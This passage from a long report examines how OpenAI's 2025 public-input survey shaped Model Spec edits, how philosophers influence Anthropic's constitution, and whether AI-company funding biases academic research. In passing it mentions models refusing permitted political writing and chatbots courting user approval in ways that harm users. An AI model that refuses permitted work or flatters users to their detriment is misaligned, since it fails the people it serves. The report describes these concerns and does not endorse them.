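The team did start collecting views. In February 2025, OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had directly informed some of its changes. Those changes were part of a major update that OpenAI was also making for other reasons, so it is hard to tell which came from the pilots.

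There is less evidence of the promised pilots of the grant teams' prototypes. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the report on the larger survey that August, describes none and doesn't mention the 2023 grants. The main link between the grants and the survey is Tyna Eloundou, who co-wrote the January 2024 account and was one of four core contributors to the survey.

### How the survey worked

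The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. According to HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, a listing of the published data, 1,012 people made 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 questions, an average of about 18 per person and 17 per question.

For each question, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their rankings. The researchers had generated three of the answers to cover a range of opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

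The Model Spec is too long to ask people to read, so OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the document's rules. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Most disagreements were over whether a model may produce political, sexual or graphic content, or criticize pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

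The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches the participants' views. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already learned from data on human preferences. Where the rules are vague, it may have relied on what people tend to like, and its agreement with the participants would then not come from the document.

The 20% disagreement figure may also overstate the Model Spec's flaws, and the Duke findings would have been useful in interpreting it. If OpenAI's participants were as inconsistent as the people choosing between kidney patients, some of the disagreement was noise that no rewording could remove. Asking participants the same question twice would have shown how much, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe doing so.

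OpenAI then turned thousands of rankings into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a model analyzed the disagreements, drafted changes to the rules, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher was slower but noticed more. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that people would want the assistant to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

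### The passage that changed

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and separated changes of principle from clarifications, which make the text better express what OpenAI already meant. It was less willing to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules.

OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the old and new wording of one adopted change. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same change.

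The October 2025 version of the Model Spec contains the new wording (OpenAI, 2025), under which the model should write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice if a user asks for one. In its *Model Release Notes* for the September update, OpenAI credits a "Collective Alignment process" with several improvements. OpenAI therefore cited and credited the survey, and made a matching change that anyone can check.

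The change is modest, though, because the old text could already have covered the speech for Candidate X. The new text mainly makes it harder for a model to refuse on the grounds that a real politician is involved.

Two other passages in the October version fit the survey's findings. One is an example in which the assistant agrees to write a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful and lacks scientific validity. The other is an instruction to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, as when someone who has lost a job and can't pay rent asks where to buy rope. The survey may not have led to either passage, since the release notes don't list which passages came from it and OpenAI was revising its guidance on self-harm that autumn anyway.

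### The proposals OpenAI turned down

Both summaries report that many participants wanted erotica for consenting adults and political content tailored to the reader, but OpenAI held back on both.

OpenAI objected to tailored political content because it could be used to target individuals on a large scale. In an example from the Model Spec, a 41-year-old father of two daughters plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant should give him relevant information and the general case for the other candidate, but no argument built around his circumstances. If it tailored the argument, anyone could pretend to be him and get propaganda aimed at men like him.

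Someone ranking four answers to the father's request sees a man who wants help thinking. The danger appears only when thousands of people make the same request about somebody else. OpenAI admits that its survey showed individual preferences on particular questions and didn't ask people to consider effects on society. That is a fair reason not to follow the result, but it also means the survey was a poor way to consult the public about this rule. OpenAI has separate rules for campaigns. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit individualised messages even if a person reviews each one before it goes out.

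OwnYourAI reports that participants' view on erotica matched what OpenAI already intended, but that the company wanted to do more research and product work first. In October 2025 the Model Spec still ruled out erotica in most contexts and said OpenAI was exploring how to allow it where age-appropriate. OpenAI notes that participants judged erotic answers without weighing children's safety or the risk that users would come to rely on the model emotionally.

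### Lessons that did and didn't carry over

If the 2023 grants shaped the survey, some of the lessons that OpenAI drew from them should show up in its design.

The Collective Dialogues team found that every session included a small minority who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and majority voting left them with results they strongly opposed. The 2025 survey looked for preferences that respondents shared, and OpenAI left the study of disagreement for later.

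Collective Dialogues had found that people still saw a process as legitimate when AI did much of the work, as long as some steps didn't use AI, such as a final vote on the policy. In 2025, OpenAI didn't take its proposed edits back to the participants, which it lists as one of the survey's weaknesses. It also worries that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate.

OpenAI let people explain their views in their own languages, which fits the trouble Rappler's team had with Filipino languages. But it required participants to read English, which excluded many of the people the grant teams had found hard to reach.

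The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), is closer in spirit to the grants. It gives the reasons behind the rankings. For each question, participants had rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria.

One question came from an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Some criteria required the assistant to state a clear moral objection, while others required it to stay neutral and not scold. The researchers also made a shorter version of the dataset with up to four compatible criteria for each question. For this question, the shorter version includes a legal warning and a challenge to the stereotype but omits both the moral objection and the neutral tone, so a company that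 trained a model on it wouldn't see that people had disagreed about moralising.

Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences among new answers. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, against 50% expected from guessing. The researchers present the dataset as a way to study disagreement and diagnose how models behave, and stress that the criteria are the participants' views, not OpenAI's. CoVal resembles the moral graph in collecting reasons, but it isn't a rule. The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because many researchers now write criteria for marking a model's answers.

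### Changes made for users' wellbeing

OpenAI changed several rules on wellbeing in the year after its study with MIT. The release notes record these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | New section called "No other objectives" |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant trained to recognise signs of distress more accurately |
| 27 October 2025 | Self-harm guidance extended to delusions and mania; new section called "Respect real-world ties" |
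| 18 December 2025 | New principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on how a model should relate to teenagers |

The "Respect real-world ties" rule in OpenAI's Model Spec matches the study best. It discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. The trial had linked both problems to heavier use. OpenAI gave the rule the spec's highest level of authority, so no developer or user can switch it off.

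The "No other objectives" section fits another concern raised in that research, that a chatbot might learn to win users' approval in ways that harm them. OpenAI describes it as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

But the release notes don't credit the study with either section, and OpenAI had a strong reason to tighten these rules whatever the research had found, because by October 2025 it was defending a lawsuit over a California teenager's suicide. The study may still have influenced what OpenAI wrote, since some of the study's researchers worked there.

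The only outside influence OpenAI credits in the release notes is that of unnamed "mental health experts", who it says guided the 3 October update to the GPT-5 Instant model. It doesn't explain what they advised.

OpenAI has also had an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a panel of outside researchers and clinicians, since mid-October 2025. The 3 October update came before the panel existed, although OpenAI may already have been talking to its members. The panel had less than two weeks to influence the changes of 27 October. It had more time before the rules for teenagers in December and the following August, but the release notes for those don't mention it either.

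The mental-health grants did not influence the 2025 changes, because OpenAI was still choosing the winners in January 2026. The larger programmes for teenagers and Anthropic's programme for wellbeing tests are newer still. The effect of Anthropic's programme could eventually be the easiest to check, because once its grantees publish their tests, a company could report its models' scores before and after a change.

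### Philosophers on the staff

The strongest case of influence is Claude's constitution. Two philosophers, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, led the writing. Anthropic's first constitution, in 2023, was a list of principles, some of them adapted from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 version is a long essay in which Anthropic explains its reasons. Both versions are public, the later one lists its authors, and Anthropic trains Claude on it.

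The effect of outside comments on the constitution is harder to trace. Anthropic hopes that its talks with clergy and academics might inform the document, but that is not yet a claim that they have changed it. If an outsider's comment did change a sentence, a reader couldn't tell from the finished document.

Employing a philosopher doesn't guarantee a visible effect on a company's models or rules. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, led a long research paper in 2024 on the ethics of advanced AI assistants, but Google's models don't have to follow it. To trace its influence, an outsider would need successive versions of the rules Google does use, with some note of where the changes came from.

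It is too early to judge the influence of the philosophers who joined companies in 2026. Harvey Lederman works on alignment and character at Anthropic, and the company's constitution covers both, so any influence he has could appear in its later versions.

### Why staff leave clearer marks

Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and dozens have written parts of it. Academics with a grant usually can't edit it. OpenAI says most updates come from public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in company policy, and new products. Outside research isn't listed separately, so an academic finding has to influence the Model Spec through one of these, most likely because an employee read it and cared.

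Academic research is also slow compared with OpenAI's planning. The company usually writes the Model Spec to describe how it wants its models to behave now or up to three months ahead. The Duke grant began in July 2022, and the first papers that credit OpenAI came out in 2024. By then the company had released GPT-4 and published the first Model Spec. A researcher who wants to affect a document like that would do better to send a short memo soon than to spend two years on a paper.

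The kind of result also affects whether research changes a company's rules. A behaviour document states what a model should do, but the Duke team produced error rates and methods for fitting a model to a person's choices, and the Democratic Inputs teams produced procedures. A procedure changes a rule only if the company uses it on an open question and accepts the answer, as OpenAI did with its own survey on political content.

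OpenAI's own researchers can also test ways to change a model's moral behaviour. In a 2026 experiment, they mixed a small share of training on "beneficial traits" into a model's ordinary training and found that its behaviour improved more broadly. They treat those traits as a starting point, and write that deciding which values AI systems should have requires "societal deliberation and collective input". The Democratic Inputs grants were meant to address that question, and three years later OpenAI still describes it as open.

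Even where the philosophers' influence is clear, it may not be large. Anthropic hired philosophers whose approach it liked, and it might have written a similar constitution without these two. Research can also influence a model without anyone outside the firm knowing. When Samuel Elgin critiques a model's moral argument and sends the firm a report, the next model may reason better because of it.

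## Does company money affect what academics study and say?

In medicine, studies of a drug or device favour the product about a quarter more often when its manufacturer sponsors them than when the funding comes from elsewhere. Researchers know much less about how company money affects philosophy. Nothing on the public record shows that OpenAI changed what the Duke team found. If its money had an effect, it was probably on which questions academics were paid to study.

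### What to look for

Suppose an AI company gives a philosopher a grant to study whether people who ask chatbots for moral advice get worse at deciding for themselves. The money might lead her to report less harm than she otherwise would. She might have wanted to study whether companies should offer moral advice at all, but applied for this project because it had funding. She might find serious harm and never publish it. Even if her study is excellent, the company might still gain, because its lobbyists can tell a senator that it pays independent philosophers to look into the problem.

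To tell whether company money affects findings, you have to compare many funded studies with many unfunded ones on the same subject. To see whether it affects which questions academics study, you could compare the people a company funded with those it turned down, or look at what the funded people worked on before. Finding an effect on publication requires the contract, or a register of the studies researchers began, so that anyone can see which ones never appeared.

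A company's motives are the hardest thing to establish. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies with tobacco companies, whose reasons for funding science became clear only when lawsuits made their internal documents public. The paper makes no claim about what technology companies intend.

### Findings

The best evidence comes from medicine, where companies and independent researchers have run thousands of similar trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. The review covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

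Sponsored studies had results that favoured the product 1.27 times as often as independent studies, and conclusions that favoured it 1.34 times as often. If 60 in every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 76 in every 100 sponsored studies would. The review found no clear difference in reported harms, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

Sponsored trials may favor the sponsor's drug more often than other trials do partly because companies tend to run expensive trials on drugs they already expect to work. But Lundh and colleagues conclude that the biases covered by standard checks of a trial's methods cannot explain the gap, so a reader who checked each sponsored trial might find nothing wrong with it.

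A newer study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, also reports that results usually favoured the sponsor. They did so in 279 of 303 trials with only industry money (92%) and 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). Both figures are likely to be higher than the rates for trials in general, because heavily cited trials probably include more successes.

Philosophy differs from drug research in two ways. A drug maker wants its trial to succeed, but it's hard to say which theory of honesty would benefit OpenAI. And a philosopher's argument is on the page, where anyone can look for mistakes.

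In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Victor Kumar points out that a philosopher with industry ties may discuss weak objections at length and dismiss strong ones in a few sentences, or draw a bolder conclusion than a fair-minded author would. Readers can check the argument, but they can't see the version an unfunded author would have written. Ciurria (2025) goes further, arguing that the biases drug companies trigger in doctors, sometimes with gifts worth less than twenty dollars, also exist in corporate-funded philosophy. That goes well beyond the evidence, because a doctor who prescribes a sponsor's pill is making a much simpler choice than a philosopher who defends a theory.

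The experiments that OpenAI has supported are closer to drug trials than to philosophical arguments, so the medical evidence applies to them more directly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the design of an experiment can bias its result. Meta's researchers once accepted a benefit to users' wellbeing as statistically significant if its p-value, the chance of seeing so large an effect when there is none, was below 0.1. When Meta and academics studied possible harms around the 2020 US election, they used a stricter standard. They found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of tests they had run, the p-value was 0.076, and they treated the drop as not significant, although it would have met the standard used for benefits.

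Correcting for many tests is good practice, so the stricter standard was the better one. The trouble is using it only for harms.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also warn that experiments lasting a few weeks can miss harms that build up over years. The MIT and OpenAI trial of ChatGPT lasted four weeks and had no group without a chatbot. Researchers with no company ties might well have made the same choices, since long trials are expensive and people drop out. But such a design is more likely to miss a slow harm than to exaggerate one, which suits the company.

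### Questions

A company can influence a field without influencing any individual researcher. From a varied group of honest academics, it can fund those whose methods or opinions suit it and leave them alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". In their example, drug companies funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that a class of drugs was safe and effective. The funding often made those researchers prominent, and their methods spread as a result.

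Companies can also fund good research on causes of harm other than their own products. Coca-Cola funded work on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so the research could be accurate and still draw attention away from cigarettes.

Something similar may have happened with social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft through funding, collaboration or a job. Ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The companies may have shifted what these scientists worked on,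 or they may have picked scientists who were already interested in users' behaviour, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company support.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for similar ties among computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company, a category in which they included OpenAI. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received such money, and 32 had at least one tie if you also count jobs and support during their studies.

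Companies seem to fund people who work on AI, whether or not they write about ethics. Among professors who worked on AI of any kind, 48 of 83 had company money. That is also 58%, so the 58% among those who wrote about ethics probably isn't evidence that companies seek out ethicists. The figures leave out 118 professors whose funding was unclear. If none of them had taken company money, the overall share would fall from 52% to 29%.

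None of this measures bias, and it is weak evidence about philosophy departments, since most philosophers need no laboratory and can more easily do without a sponsor. But selective funding could affect philosophy as it does other fields. Kumar imagines companies funding philosophers who argue that a world without work can still be meaningful, or that relying on AI need not weaken people's intellectual virtues. The literature would then favor views that suit the companies, even if every author were sincere and every paper sound.

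OpenAI probably did not divert the Duke researchers from other questions. They had been working on moral judgment and algorithms for years before it funded them, and they used the grant for work on kidney patients, a subject OpenAI would be unlikely to choose if it wanted to steer them towards its chatbot.

Selection fits this case better. OpenAI chose a team that already believed a machine could help people make moral decisions. A philosopher who opposes building a moral GPS would have been an odd choice for a project called "Making Moral AI". One grant can't show a pattern, though. The Democratic Inputs programme would be a better test, because nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten won. Someone with access to the applications could check whether OpenAI passed over teams that wanted the public to decide whether to release a model, as well as how it should behave.

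### Publication and the terms of grants

OpenAI's nonprofit has disclosed only that it may ask for a written agreement and regular reports. However, universities' own rules limit what a sponsor can demand.

At Duke, sponsors contract with the university, as the template in Law Insider's *Sponsored Research Agreement* (2020) shows. Duke's *Research data policy FAQs* require an authorised official to review and sign any agreement about who owns shared data. An older version of Duke's *Policy on Research Records*, in its 2013 faculty handbook, says that outside sponsors may have the right to review the data and records from work they pay for. OpenAI may therefore have been able to see the Duke team's raw results as well as its papers. Duke has since gathered its rules into a new *Research Policy Manual*, which replaces the earlier versions.

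Other universities' rules show what is normal. The University of Oregon's *Proprietary Research* policy does not let sponsors veto publication. It allows them up to 60 days to comment on a paper and check it for proprietary data, or up to 90 if the university also needs to protect an invention. A model clause from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives the sponsor 45 days. UNC's *Intellectual property* guidance bars restrictions on publishing except in unusual cases negotiated by authorised officials, and forbids researchers from making informal deals.

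If Duke's contract with OpenAI resembles these, the company could read drafts and ask for changes but couldn't stop a paper. It might still be able to keep its confidential information from being published. UIDP, a body that brings universities and companies together, notes from the industry side that results may depend on such information and that the company keeps the right to control its disclosure. This hardly matters for the kidney studies, which used answers from online volunteers, but it matters much more for research on private ChatGPT conversations.

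A right to publish doesn't guarantee that researchers will. *Industry sponsored studies may need more protections* reports that fewer than 1% of clinical trial contracts set up an independent committee to guarantee publication. Researchers also abandon dull or disappointing studies without prompting from a sponsor.

Sinnott-Armstrong's refusal to discuss the grant with TechCrunch is weak evidence that the grant came with a secrecy clause. A clause would explain the refusal, but so would a request from OpenAI to leave the press to its own staff, a policy of not discussing unfinished research, or a lack of time.

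There is no evidence that OpenAI kept the team from publishing, and five papers that thank the company have come out. Those papers can't show whether the team also wrote something it didn't publish. The agreement would show whether OpenAI had any say in what the team published, and either Duke or OpenAI could release it.

### Reputation

The best-known critics worry more about what companies gain from associating with academics than about individual findings. In a 2019 article for The Intercept, Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT, argued that companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally binding restrictions. Abdalla and Abdalla cite the article's account of how Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, got advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should fund.

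Meredith Whittaker, who left Google after helping to organise protests there, made a related argument about capture in 2021. She argued that universities depend on a few companies for data and computing power, so those companies can shape AI research without telling anyone what to write. Thao Phan and colleagues argue that ethics can give companies credibility, because a company that works with academics can benefit from their reputation for caring about more than profit.

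Abdalla and Abdalla describe a 1990 trial in Mississippi over the harm from cigarettes, in which the tobacco industry showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools its research council had supported. The industry could do this even if the research itself was good.

AI companies mention philosophers when it helps them. The Week reports Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. He gets credit for this even if nobody can find out who the philosophers were or what they advised.

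But the charge of reputation-building doesn't fit the Duke grant well, because OpenAI barely publicised it. It fits the Democratic Inputs and mental-health grants better, since OpenAI announced both widely.

### The case for taking the money

Even critics accept that some research is impossible without the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) say they do not want an absolute firewall between academics and industry, because collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps their ideas reach products. Nobody outside OpenAI could have analysed three million ChatGPT conversations without its help.

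The Duke team can't use this defence, because the team needed only money to pay researchers and participants, not secret data or special access to a model. Its better argument is that money for such work is scarce, since its two earlier grants together came to less than half of what OpenAI reportedly paid.

Kumar's defence is that philosophy already leans the other way. He thinks most writing on AI ethics is negative, partly because a paper that finds a problem with AI is easier to publish than one that praises it. On his view, a few industry-funded enthusiasts only keep the field from being even more lopsided. (He says he has never taken AI companies' money, and he acknowledges a grant from the John Templeton Foundation and a research consortium.)

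Craig Callender, a philosopher of science at UC San Diego, replied that the number of papers doesn't measure their influence. Most of the money for research linking tobacco to lung cancer came from public and nonprofit sources, but the industry's smaller share still had an outsized effect. Industry-funded reports appear disproportionately often in congressional testimony and the news. Kumar may well be right that careers reward criticism of AI, but this doesn't answer Callender, because one respectable paper is enough for a senator who wants a reason not to regulate.

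Defenders can also point to published results that a funder wouldn't like. The Duke papers look like a good example, because they dwell on the limits of the approach OpenAI was paying for. Researchers trying to please a sponsor would probably have led with the 90% accuracy.

The papers are decent evidence that nobody dictated the findings. They are weaker evidence of general independence, because the results don't threaten OpenAI. It doesn't sell software for allocating kidneys, and it won't lose ChatGPT customers over a finding that people waver between two patients. The trial with MIT is a harder test, since OpenAI's own staff co-authored the finding that heavy use is linked to dependence. The hardest test would be a funded paper arguing that OpenAI should stop doing something profitable, but none of the projects described here was designed to study a question that could lead to that conclusion.

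### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to tell readers who funded the work. In July 2026, Callender and Cailin O'Connor of UC Irvine published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require this disclosure. O'Connor told *Science* that links between industry and philosophy had grown greatly over the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), O'Connor and Callender write that norms of disclosure in philosophy are "basically non-existent". More than 200 people signed the letter within days, according to 许's Chinese-language article *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (2026).

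The letter covers more than grants. The extract in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026) lists consulting, investments, unpaid advice, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Kumar supports disclosure but thinks including close personal relationships goes too far. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, worried about having to report every conference trip a company had helped pay for.

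Some journals already have such rules. The *Publishing ethics* page of *Philosophy of Science*, for example, requires every author to declare competing interests. The Duke papers name OpenAI in their acknowledgements, so they meet the letter's main demand.

Many authors don't follow disclosure rules, however. *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* all require disclosure, yet a reader could have spotted an industry tie in only 20% of the social media papers, though 49% had one. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties recent enough to report. The true numbers are probably higher, because when Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs against public records, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

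Disclosure also doesn't address selection, because readers who learn that OpenAI funded a paper still can't read one that went unwritten without its funding. Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, asked whether journals would eventually refuse company-funded papers. Callender said the letter asks for transparency, not separation, though he thinks tobacco money can justify stricter measures. The University of California, for example, may accept tobacco money only after a special review.

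A pooled fund run by a third party protects researchers' independence further, because no single company picks who gets the money. In its 2024 *Form 990*, OpenAI's nonprofit lists its largest grant of the year as $1 million to Meridian Prime, a Brooklyn charity, for the "AI Safety Fund", which combines money from several AI companies and philanthropists. A pool like this protects researchers who annoy one company, but gives less protection to those who annoy all of them, for instance by arguing that chatbots shouldn't give moral advice.

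Funders can also give up control over publication, as Anthropic has promised to do with its wellbeing grants.

Philosophers can also look for money outside AI companies. Weinberg (2026) reports in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, gave the London School of Economics $5.3 million for a group that will study the largest challenges from AI and how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings. That is about three times what OpenAI's nonprofit spent on moral questions and public input in 2022 and 2023. Good Ventures doesn't sell a chatbot, but it has its own priorities, and one of its founders, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook.

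At a Harvard panel on 14 October 2026, speakers from the Lyceum Project, which brings philosophers and AI researchers together around Aristotle's ideas, argued that companies should have only a limited role in funding such work. The Harvard Crimson's *Lyceum Project Leaders Talk Corporate Funding and AI in Education* (2026) quotes Alexandra Mitsotaki, who is affiliated with the project, as saying she would not like "super AI companies" to fund it. She told the newspaper afterwards that funding becomes a problem if it takes away people's freedom to express all their opinions, but that she still wanted companies in the conversation. A contract could protect that freedom for the people a company funds, but it wouldn't help people the company had decided not to fund because of their opinions.
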